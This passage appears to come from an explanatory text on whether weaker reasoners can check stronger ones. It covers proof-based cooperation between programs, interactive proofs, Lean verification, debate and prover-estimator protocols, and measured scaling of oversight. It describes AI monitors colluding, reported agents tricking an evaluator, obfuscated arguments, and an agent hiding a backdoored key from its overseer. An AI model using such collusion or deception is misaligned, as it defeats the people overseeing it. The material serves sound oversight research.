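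The reason is a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch proved in 2016. Let □ₖP mean that P has a proof of at most k characters, and let P(k) be a statement about the number k. Roughly, the theorem is:

if the system proves that □ₖP(k) → P(k) for every k, then it also proves P(k) for every k above some threshold

Let P(k) be the statement that two DupocBots with budget k cooperate. If P(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both programs find it and cooperate, so P(k) is true. The system can prove this implication from the programs' code, so the theorem applies.

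The proof of the theorem resembles the proof of Löb's original theorem but also tracks proof lengths in characters. For the DupocBots, it uses a sentence L equivalent to "if L has a proof of at most g characters, then the two programs cooperate", where g is much smaller than k.

1. Suppose that L has such a proof. Adding a formal check of that proof turns it into a proof that the programs cooperate. Since g is much smaller than k, the result still fits within k characters.
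2. Both programs find this longer proof and cooperate. So if L has a proof of at most g characters, the programs cooperate, which is what L states.
3. Steps 1 and 2 are therefore a proof of L. They work in the same way for every large k, so writing them out for a particular k takes a fixed number of characters plus roughly the number of digits in k. For large k, this is less than g.
4. So L does have a proof of at most g characters, and by step 2 the programs cooperate.

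The argument shows that a threshold exists without giving its value. It also doesn't depend on the order in which the programs try possible proofs. Trying every string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that two DupocBots that tried this proof first would finish in a fraction of a second.

The same argument applies to two CupodBots, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". A short proof that they defect would make them defect, so for large k such a proof exists, and both get 0. The program that cooperates by default ends up worse off. The two shekel players who each reasoned two steps deep made wrong assumptions about each other, but each CupodBot correctly proves that the other will defect. They would do better with less reasoning power. Two CupodBots with budgets of 10 characters can't prove anything, so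 they cooperate and get 2 each.

Specialists can also be misled by self-fulfilling proofs. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and stated that this program would cooperate with one that always cooperates. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that the program defects against every opponent if its budget is large enough. If the program proved the quoted sentence, it would defect, and the sentence would be true whatever the opponent did because its "if" part would be false. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, the program therefore finds a proof.

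### Unequal budgets and different axioms

Two proof-searching programs don't need equal budgets to cooperate. Critch proved that DupocBot-type programs with budgets m and n cooperate whenever both budgets are above a certain threshold, even if one is a million times the other. The program with the smaller budget proves what its opponent's search will lead to without repeating the search, which would be far too long.

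For this theorem, each program gets an extra allowance that grows with the length of its opponent's code. Without the allowance, a big enough gap between the programs' budgets would prevent cooperation. A program's code contains its budget, so a proof about the program has to include that number in some form. If the number is two million digits long and the proof writes it out in full, the proof won't fit into a million characters.

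If one budget is below the threshold, both programs defect. DupocBot(10) proves nothing and defects. A DupocBot with a huge budget can't prove that DupocBot(10) will cooperate, because that is false, so it defects too. Each gets 0 instead of 2, but the stronger program doesn't exploit the weaker one.

Critch's theorem is a clear case of a weaker reasoner establishing what a stronger one will do. However, the weaker program proves only that its opponent will cooperate in this one game, and the proof doesn't show how the opponent would behave in another.

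The programs can also differ in logical strength. Barasz and colleagues showed that two FairBots with different axioms still cooperate if both can prove every theorem of some common system, provided that this system is strong enough for Löb's theorem and can prove that both FairBots can prove its theorems. One FairBot can even assume that Peano Arithmetic is consistent while the other assumes that it is inconsistent, because the proof of cooperation uses neither assumption.

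The false axiom is still dangerous with other opponents. Suppose an opponent cooperates only if it finds a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic. It will never find one, so it defects. But the FairBot that assumes a contradiction exists can "prove" that this opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates and gets −1.

Some gaps in logical strength do prevent cooperation. Let PA stand for Peano Arithmetic, PA+1 for PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 for PA+1 with the extra axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. Barasz and colleagues define a family of programs called WaitFairBot, one for each number K. WaitFairBot cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that its opponent will cooperate. PA+K is consistent for every K, but an opponent has to prove this to be sure that WaitFairBot will cooperate, and the proof takes stronger axioms than PA+K. Barasz and colleagues report, with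 only a sketch of the argument, that within a broad class of programs that decide by proof, any program that defects against unconditional defectors will fail to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

Programs that use different methods can cooperate too. Oesterheld proved that DupocBot cooperates with the simulating program, which has no axioms and proves nothing. The simulating program cooperates either by chance or because it copies DupocBot's move. If DupocBot finds a proof that the simulating program cooperates, DupocBot cooperates, and then the simulating program does too, so Löb's theorem applies again. The program that checks for an identical copy defects against both.

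### Equal power and opposite defaults

When DupocBot meets CupodBot with the same budget, the two programs have equal reasoning power and differ only in what they do when they can't prove anything. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate, but couldn't prove it. They considered an argument from symmetry, since each program looks like the other with the two actions swapped. But swapping the actions in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof system that both programs use.

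Duclaux and colleagues solved this by choosing a proof system in which the actions are interchangeable. It consists of Peano Arithmetic and two new symbols, one for cooperating and one for defecting. A single extra axiom states that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. The system includes this axiom in both orders. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take any proof and swap the two symbols throughout. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic don't contain the symbols, the extra axiom turns into its other version, and every logical step remains valid. The result is a proof of the swapped statement, with the same length.
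2. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot. CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects against CupodBot. Swapping the actions turns DupocBot into CupodBot and the first statement into the second. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would then have proved that CupodBot cooperates, which would be false. A sound system can't prove this.
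4. So both searches fail. DupocBot defects, as it does by default, and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds at every budget, so giving both programs more reasoning power doesn't help CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues checked the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean, along with their other results about how particular programs play against each other. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean.

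The table gives the payoffs when the programs share a large budget, with the row program's payoff first.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, −1 |
| CupodBot | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

DupocBot does at least as well as CupodBot against all four opponents. Critch and colleagues suggest that companies or governments that are about to reveal their inner workings should first adopt policies like DupocBot's. Their suggestion rests on an analogy rather than a theorem, since institutions don't decide by searching for formal proofs.

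### Proving that a search failed

In the game between DupocBot and CupodBot, DupocBot tries to prove that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot tries to prove that DupocBot defects. Both statements are true, but neither program can prove its statement within its budget, since each statement is true only because the program it describes fails to find a proof.

A successful search is easy to certify, because the proof it finds is the evidence. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that certifying a failed search can require a longer proof than any the search covered. AntiBot plays against a copy of itself and searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that it will defect. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Any such proof would therefore be wrong, so a sound system has none. The search fails, and AntiBot defects. Any proof that the search fails must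 be longer than k characters, because one that fit within k characters would amount to a proof of that length that AntiBot defects, which cannot exist.

When a search for a proof of up to k characters fails, a long enough proof can always confirm the failure by listing every string of up to k characters and checking that none of them works. Even when k is a hundred, this list is far too long for any computer. Whether a much shorter proof of the failure exists depends on a question about consistency, because an inconsistent system proves everything. Proving that the search finds nothing therefore in effect proves that the system reaches no contradiction within about k characters.

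Peano Arithmetic can't prove that it is consistent, but for any particular n it can prove that no proof of up to n characters reaches a contradiction. According to *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018), Harvey Friedman showed that the shortest such proof has at least n^ε characters for some fixed ε above zero, and Pavel Pudlák showed that it has at most some fixed power of n. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) reports that logicians have lowered the upper limit to a fixed multiple of n for certain systems with finitely many axioms. Even a proof of 2n characters would be too long for a program limited to proofs of n characters, and nobody knows whether a proof of about n characters exists.

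This gap in knowledge affects some very simple games. One of the programs that Duclaux and colleagues tested cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's. When it plays DupocBot, its search for a proof fails and it cooperates. A person reading the code would see this immediately, because people assume that arithmetic is consistent. To cooperate, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k characters that its opponent's k-character search fails. If such a proof exists, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DupocBot defects and gets a payoff of 3.

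PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed, has the same difficulty. FairBot cooperates with programs that always cooperate, so it gets 2 where it could have had 3 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this loss by cooperating only if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

PrudentBot needs the stronger system, PA+1, only for the second check. To confirm that FairBot would defect against an unconditional defector, PrudentBot must show that FairBot's search fails, which means showing that PA doesn't prove a falsehood. PA+1 can prove this, but PA can't prove it about itself. With the extra axiom, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. If it used PA for both checks, two PrudentBots would defect against each other. FairBot can cooperate with PrudentBot without the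 extra axiom.

Critch and colleagues asked whether a version of PrudentBot with a limited budget could exist. Duclaux and colleagues built one that makes both checks in the same system, with the same limit of k characters. For large k, two copies of it cooperate if a proof that a search has failed can fit into the budget, and defect if it can't. The same is true when it meets DupocBot. Whether such a proof can fit is an open question. Pudlák's upper limit suggests that a larger budget for the second check might replace the extra axiom, but Duclaux and colleagues gave both checks the same budget.

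Most games between such programs don't depend on that question. Duclaux and colleagues examined all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against its own copy but leaving out PrudentBot. They proved the outcome of 69 pairings for every large enough shared budget. For the other nine, they proved only what would happen under each possible answer to the question.

These results all assume equal budgets. With a large enough budget, CupodBot could go through DupocBot's entire search inside a proof. If DupocBot were going to defect, CupodBot could then prove it and defect too. Greater reasoning power would protect CupodBot in this case, though the extra budget would probably have to be enormous.

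### When programs see only part of each other

Real agents rarely see each other's code. Barasz and colleagues concede that perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial, as are the extremely long computations their programs might need. They doubt that the results apply directly to people, and consider governments and companies only a somewhat closer match. Code can be visible when AI systems write programs to act for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models submit programs that could read each other's code, and found both cooperative and deceptive strategies among the programs. But the models are large neural networks, and nobody can yet prove much about what they will do.

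Uncertainty alone doesn't rule out this kind of cooperation. Critch and colleagues analysed a version of DupocBot that can still read its opponent's full code, but cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with at least that probability. When two copies with large budgets meet, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90 percent if q is 95 percent.

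Duclaux and colleagues replaced the code with a belief, which is a list of probabilities for which of eight known programs the opponent is. Each program works out what it would do against each of the eight, and cooperates if the ones it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, its level of caution. Suppose DupocBot receives a belief of 50 percent for another DupocBot, 35 percent for a program that always cooperates and 15 percent for one that always defects. It cooperates if α is 0.8 and defects if α is 0.9. An opponent can exploit DupocBot under this rule, because DupocBot may cooperate with a program that always defects.

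The researchers measured transparency by how much of the uncertainty about the opponent the belief removes:

t = 1 − H/3

where H is the average number of bits of uncertainty that remain, and 3 is the number of bits needed to pick out one of eight programs. At t = 0 the programs learn nothing about each other, and at t = 1 they know exactly which program they face.

Mutual defection was an equilibrium at every level of transparency. Equilibria in which both players always cooperate appeared only above a threshold level of transparency, which rose as caution increased. The table gives this threshold for beliefs that favour programs that behave like the real opponent, and for beliefs that favour programs with similar code.

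| Caution α | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar behaviour | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Similar code | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. The outcome changed abruptly at the threshold. With a caution of 0.8 and beliefs about behaviour, the number of populations that reached full cooperation went from none at a transparency of 0.47 to all of them at 0.48. Below the thresholds, populations almost always ended in mutual defection, though within a few narrow ranges of transparency they kept cycling.

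These figures come from eight small programs and one game. They also assume that proofs of failure don't fit into the budget, which is still an open question. If such proofs do fit, populations still reach full cooperation when transparency is high, but there is no longer a single transparency threshold above which full cooperation is always possible.

A more general theorem in the same paper doesn't depend on the choice of programs. If each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, seeing part of the opponent's program makes no difference, and players who don't randomise can reach only the equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a player who can only run tests on the opponent's program, when that program can tell the tests from the real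 game.

Most discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma treat more cooperation as good, but it may be unwelcome when the players are AI systems that are supposed to keep each other in check. Some supervision methods have one AI system monitor another, or have two systems debate each other. Suppose each system would gain by reporting the other's misconduct, but both would prefer that neither reported than that both did. Then they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation means both keep quiet. Duclaux and colleagues call this collusion, and conclude that designers of such methods should pay attention to how much the systems can learn about each other.

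They cite reports on incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. They do not claim that the agents did this by reading each other's source code. AI systems can also know things about each other without seeing source code, such as that they are copies of the same model, but that may not be enough for them to collude. When GPT-5.2 learned that its partner in the cat-and-dog game was a copy of itself, it relied on a shared code that didn't exist.

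## Checking an answer without trusting the reasoner

A DupocBot with a modest budget can prove that a far more powerful opponent will cooperate, because a short proof of this exists. Outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, short proofs also often let a weak checker certify an answer it could never have found, even if the much stronger reasoner that found it may be lying. This is the best evidence against the claim that a weaker reasoner cannot certify a stronger one, although the checker certifies only the answer, not the reasoner.

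### Answers that are easy to check

Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand means trying one possible divisor after another, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes a single multiplication. Similarly, there are about 5 × 10^47 ways to colour a map of 100 countries with three colours, and finding one in which no neighbours match may take a very long search. Anyone can confirm such a colouring by looking once at each border. The check is the same however capable or honest the source is, and even if the colouring was a guess.

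NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Most computer scientists believe that answering some of these questions takes far longer than checking a proof of the answer, though nobody has proved it. A "no" can be harder to certify. For example, a valid colouring proves that a map can be coloured with three colours, but nobody knows how to write a short proof for every map that can't.

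### Questioning an untrusted prover

A checker can certify more if it can ask questions. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a checker tosses coins and questions a prover instead of only reading a written proof. An interactive proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the checker of any true statement of the relevant kind, and sound, meaning that no prover, however powerful, has more than a small chance of convincing the checker of a false one.

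A well-known example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. Giving that renumbering proves that they are isomorphic. If they are not isomorphic, nobody knows a method that always gives a short written proof of that. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found an interactive proof that works for every non-isomorphic pair.

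Take a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles. Both graphs have six points and six lines, and every point has two neighbours.

| Graph | Lines |
|---|---|
| Hexagon | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6, 6–1 |
| Two triangles | 1–2, 2–3, 3–1, 4–5, 5–6, 6–4 |

To test the claim that they are not isomorphic, the checker and the prover repeat these steps:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs. Suppose it picks the triangles.
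2. The checker renumbers the points at random and sends the prover the new list of lines. If points 1 to 6 become 4, 1, 6, 2, 5 and 3, the list is 1–4, 1–6, 4–6, 2–3, 2–5, 3–5.
3. The prover names the graph that the list came from. Points 1, 4 and 6 form a triangle, so it answers "two triangles".

The checker rejects the claim if the prover is ever wrong. Suppose now that the claim is false because both graphs are hexagons with different numbering. Any list the checker sends is equally likely to have come from either graph, so the prover can only guess, whatever its computing power. The chance that it guesses right in all n rounds is

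1/2^n

which is 1 in 1,024 after 10 rounds and less than one in a billion after 30.

With thousands of points, the prover might need a lot of computation, but the checker still only tosses coins and renumbers points. The coin tosses must stay secret, because a prover that could see them would always answer correctly.

Building on work by several others, Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs let a polynomial-time checker verify the answer to any question that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, even if settling it would take exponentially long. One such question is which player can force a win from a given position in Hex, on a board of any size. Interactive proofs apply only to questions that some computer could settle, so they don't get around Rice's theorem.

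### Proofs that AI models write in Lean

The proof-checking language Lean makes practical use of the fact that proofs can be easy to check. Its kernel is a small proof checker, like the one in Amin's self-modifying software, so nobody has to trust the person or AI model that wrote the proof.

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version of the proof followed the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts in that release as a form of raw research data. OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups that would try to understand them.

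People can therefore have good reason to accept a proof before they understand it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen discusses an OpenAI proof that extends a theorem he proved in 2016. He presumes that the proof is correct, citing the Lean version, but expects to need time to digest it.

The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, someone might write the equation in Goldbach's conjecture, n = p + q for two primes p and q, in Lean as "n − p − q = 0". But Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, ...) stops at 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. The formal equation therefore holds whenever p + q is at least n. Lean would accept a valid proof that picks two large primes, but this would not prove Goldbach's conjecture.

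Checking a statement usually takes far less work than checking its proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents an earlier set of results, and the tokens needed to find them would have cost roughly $2,000. The model also translated each argument into Lean. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI listed the twelve main formal statements and the axioms behind each, so a person checking the translation has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. The axioms need checking because a false one can make false statements provable. A careful reader also has to check the definitions the statements use.

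People can take longer to do even this reduced task than a model takes to produce more proofs. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

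### The attack on HAWK

An answer can also be easy to check because someone can run it. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of confirming who sent a message. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Each signer keeps one key secret and publishes another. Anyone who could work out the secret key from the public one could forge signatures.

HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who directed it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave project-management advice. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected computation needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

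The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) explains in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* that the attack extends well-known tools and needs no fundamentally new mathematics. The experts therefore already had the theory they needed.

A sceptic can test the attack by generating a new pair of keys, giving the program only the public one and seeing whether it recovers the secret one. The Hacker News (2026) gives an expected running time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that a cryptographer independently confirmed the result within about five hours of the public announcement, and that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next morning. The designers had known about the attack since June, so the time from announcement to withdrawal doesn't show how long they needed to evaluate it.

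This test covers only the smallest version, a weakened one that the designers had published as a challenge. Attacking the larger keys is still impractical, so the estimate that they have about half their intended security relies on mathematical analysis.

The same model also improved an attack on a version of AES, a widely used cipher, reduced from the usual 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. Nobody can run the attack, because it would require the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. The model found it in a week, but two researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The same model found both attacks, so its capability can't explain why the HAWK attack was much easier to check. The main reason is that a program could carry out the HAWK attack from start to finish.

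### Debate

Most of the work people want from AI has no formal proof or program to test it, so people have to judge it themselves. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which online research made people more confident in an AI system's answers even when the answers were wrong.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two strong AI systems argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge, and one wins if the other loses. The method is supposed to work because an honest debater can lead the judge to a specific false claim in the opponent's argument.

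Suppose a company has a ledger of 1,024 payments, and the first debater gives a false total. The second debater objects, so the first has to give separate totals for the two halves of the ledger. If these add up to the false total, at least one of them is wrong. The second debater chooses a half with a wrong total, and the first divides it again. After ten divisions, they are arguing about a single payment, and the judge only has to look up that payment to know which debater was wrong.

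Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to describe the benefit of debate. A judge with polynomial time can settle only questions that are easy to answer directly. If one AI system offers a written argument, the judge can also settle questions in NP. A debate between two perfect players extends this to every question that a computer can settle with polynomial memory, the same class that Shamir's interactive proofs cover. Debate also works when one step of a computation is to ask a person whether an answer is helpful, because the debate can end with that question. Shamir's method can't handle such a step because it has to turn every step into algebra.

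The theorem assumes that the judge is right about the final small claim and that both debaters play perfectly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem also assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. With limited computing power, an honest debater may not be able to find the false claim.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

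In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which had arisen in debate experiments. A dishonest debater can turn an easy question into a set of very hard ones.

Suppose the first debater falsely claims that 8,051 is prime. A composite number always has a factor between 2 and its square root, which here is about 89.7, so the debater divides the numbers from 2 to 89 into intervals and states that none of them contains a factor. The second, honest debater can point to the interval that contains 83, and then to 83 itself. But if the number is the product of two random 300-digit primes, there is no known fast way to find either factor. Both debaters can still quickly establish that the number is composite with the Miller–Rabin test, which doesn't reveal the factors. The honest debater then knows that one of the intervals must contain a factor but not which one, and so loses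 by picking the wrong interval.

The judge can't solve this by siding with the second debater whenever it claims there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater could make the same claim about a correct argument.

In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which avoids the problem by requiring one debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The other debater then has to find a faulty step, and the judge examines only a small part of the argument. An honest debater can win with work proportional to the argument's length, even against an opponent with far more computing power. The method assumes that such a complete argument exists and is short enough to write. For a large change to a program, the debater would have to explain why every piece of the code works and answer every plausible criticism in advance.

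### Betting on probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, still repeatedly divides a claim into smaller ones but no longer requires anyone to find the flaw. The first debater is the prover, and the second is the estimator, which only assigns probabilities.

Before the first round, the prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability for the main claim. The prover earns an opening reward more often when the estimator considers its answer likely. Each round then goes as follows:

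1. The prover splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and can bet that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim for the next round.

A human judgement settles the final bet, and the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims settle each earlier bet. The prover therefore profits if it can predict where the estimator will contradict itself.

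Return to the claim that a large composite number is prime, and suppose that exactly one of ten intervals contains a factor. The estimator can state that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This agrees with its opening statement that the number is composite, and gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either. If it picks a subclaim, bets that 90 percent is too low and gets an immediate verdict, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average it gets

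0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The bet brings the prover nothing on average, and it has already missed the opening reward by giving the wrong answer.

A prover that did know where the factor was could win this bet. The theorem therefore lets the estimator run the prover's algorithm as part of its calculation, so the estimator can use whatever the prover can work out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the number of subclaims per round, q, as a small fixed number, and they proved that the estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. The computing power it needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

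An honest prover wins only if it can answer every subclaim that comes up and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε.

In the paper's example, the claim is that a majority of studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives ρ = 4. A conclusion that depends on every one of 100 subclaims has ρ = 100, so a 1 percent doubt about each subclaim could leave the conclusion completely uncertain.

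Stability also affects the cost. With d rounds of division, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an expected payoff of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

For ρ = 4 and three rounds, the payoff is 1/256. The estimator has to keep its errors smaller than that, and its work grows with the square of the precision it needs, so the work is multiplied by at least 65,536.

A correct but unstable argument loses, because the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. This makes the method less useful when correct arguments are unstable, but an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the mistake, and the July 2026 version uses the new definition. The results also assume that training has brought the debaters to an equilibrium. Experiments are needed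 to measure how accurately people and weak models judge actual debates.

### Training models to give checkable answers

Developers can also train a model to produce answers that a weaker checker can verify. In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues proposed prover-verifier games for this purpose. In these games, a weak but trusted verifier learns to judge answers while a stronger prover learns to persuade it, whether or not the answer is right. The verifier must therefore learn to rely on evidence that is hard to fake.

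Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied this idea to language models in 2024, using school mathematics problems. They rewarded a prover model for convincing a smaller verifier model, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role and with wrong ones when it played a "sneaky" role. Over several rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful solutions, but worse at spotting errors in the sneaky ones. A model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems, but people found its solutions harder to check.

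A verifier that learns its job this way comes with no guarantee. Noga Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (also in 2024) instead used a fixed verifier that mathematicians can prove sound, and trained models to convince it. They call the results self-proving models. Their test problem was to find the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 30 and 42 the answer is 6, and a model can prove it by supplying the equation

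3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6

Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides the left side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. The verifier only has to check the equation and confirm that 6 divides both numbers.

A small language model trained on examples of accepted proofs gave the right answer about 99 percent of the time but proved it only about 60 percent of the time. Further training on the verifier's verdicts raised the proof rate to about 78 percent. A model trained on examples with the intermediate steps written out reached a proof rate of 96 percent. An unproved answer may still be right, but users can tell which answers the verifier has accepted and rely only on those.

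Leech and colleagues report a comparable figure for research mathematics: 42 percent of the results in OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 came with a complete proof in Lean. For the others, mathematicians still have to follow at least part of the argument themselves.

### When even a stronger overseer cannot tell

The checker is the weaker party in all these methods. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes tasks where even a stronger overseer has trouble judging a weaker agent's work.

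Suppose an overseer asks an agent to generate a random 256-bit string by tossing a coin for each bit. The agent could instead choose a secret 100-bit number x, put 111 in front of it and apply SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. The result looks random, but if the overseer uses it as an encryption key, anyone who knows x can recreate the key and read the messages.

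SHA-256 is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. To find out whether the agent cheated, the overseer would have to search the 2^100 possible values of x, which would take about 40 billion years at a trillion values a second. The agent computed the function only once. Even an overseer a billion times as fast as the agent would give the honest and dishonest strings the same reward, so the agent would have no incentive to toss the coins.

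The opposite task is easy to oversee. If the overseer wants a string that does come from SHA-256 in this way, the agent can reveal x, and the overseer can confirm it with one computation. As a reader's comment on Arbital's page explains, x is then a short proof that the agent did well. In the original task, the only short proof is an x showing that the agent did badly, which a cheating agent will not reveal.

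Arbital's other examples divide in the same way. An agent that fills in part of a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions can justify its entries by showing the rest of its solution. Without this, a stronger overseer might solve the puzzle differently and not know whether the puzzle could be completed from the agent's entries. But an agent that draws a picture of a cat has no short way to prove that the picture contains no hidden message.

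The overseer could try to read the agent's reasoning to see how it produced the string. That would require some understanding of how the agent's mind works, and Arbital favors a solution with weaker assumptions. For the random string, the overseer can toss 256 coins of its own after receiving the string and flip each bit whose coin lands heads. The result is random whatever the agent did. Arbital suggests that requiring provable randomness probably wouldn't help much with other kinds of task. Drawing a cat, for example, takes many deliberate choices, and any of them could carry part of a message.

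## How oversight degrades as the capability gap grows

Theorems about debate or interactive proofs rarely give an actual overseer's error rate, or how quickly that rate rises as the overseen model improves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model trying to get past it. Language models play both roles, and each model gets one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an adversary. The usual Elo formula converts the difference between the overseer's rating and the adversary's into the overseer's chance of winning.

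### From general capability to skill at a game

Engels and colleagues took each model's general capability, g, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They assume that a model's rating in a particular game depends on g in three stages. Below some level g₁, the model is too weak to play properly, and its rating stays at a minimum, E₁. Above a higher level g₂, it already plays as well as the game allows. Between the two, its rating rises in a straight line:

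game rating = E₁ + m(g − g₁)

The slope m is the number of points that a model gains in the game for each extra point of general capability.

A counting game shows all three stages. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16. When language models wrote programs to play this game, the weakest models had roughly equal ratings. Stronger models did better until their programs used the winning method, after which more capability made no difference.

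The researchers then applied the same approach to four games that resemble real oversight. The table gives their estimates of how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points ahead in general capability, using intermediate overseers wherever they help.

| Game | Overseer's task | Overseer's slope | Adversary's slope | Success (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden saboteur in a group | Steeper | Shallower | 13.5 |
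| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Rising | About flat | 51.7 |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw hidden in a program | Nearly flat | Steep | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Rising | About flat | 9.4 |

With a success rate of 51.7 percent, the judge in Debate has almost no ability left to tell the two sides apart, because a coin toss would be right half the time. The much lower rates in the other games aren't directly comparable, because an overseer who acted at random in them would almost never win.

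All four figures are also extrapolations. The models in the study had general ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. To estimate the figures at a 400-point gap, Engels and colleagues extended their fitted lines beyond the strongest model they tested and assumed that neither side's skill would level off.

### Why the slopes matter as much as the gap

Suppose an overseer and a model have equal general capability and are evenly matched in some game. The model then gains 400 points of general capability while the overseer stays the same. The overseer's chance of winning depends on how much of that gain carries over to the game.

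| Model's slope | Its lead in the game | Overseer's chance (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 24 |
| 1 | 400 | 9 |
| 2 | 800 | 1 |

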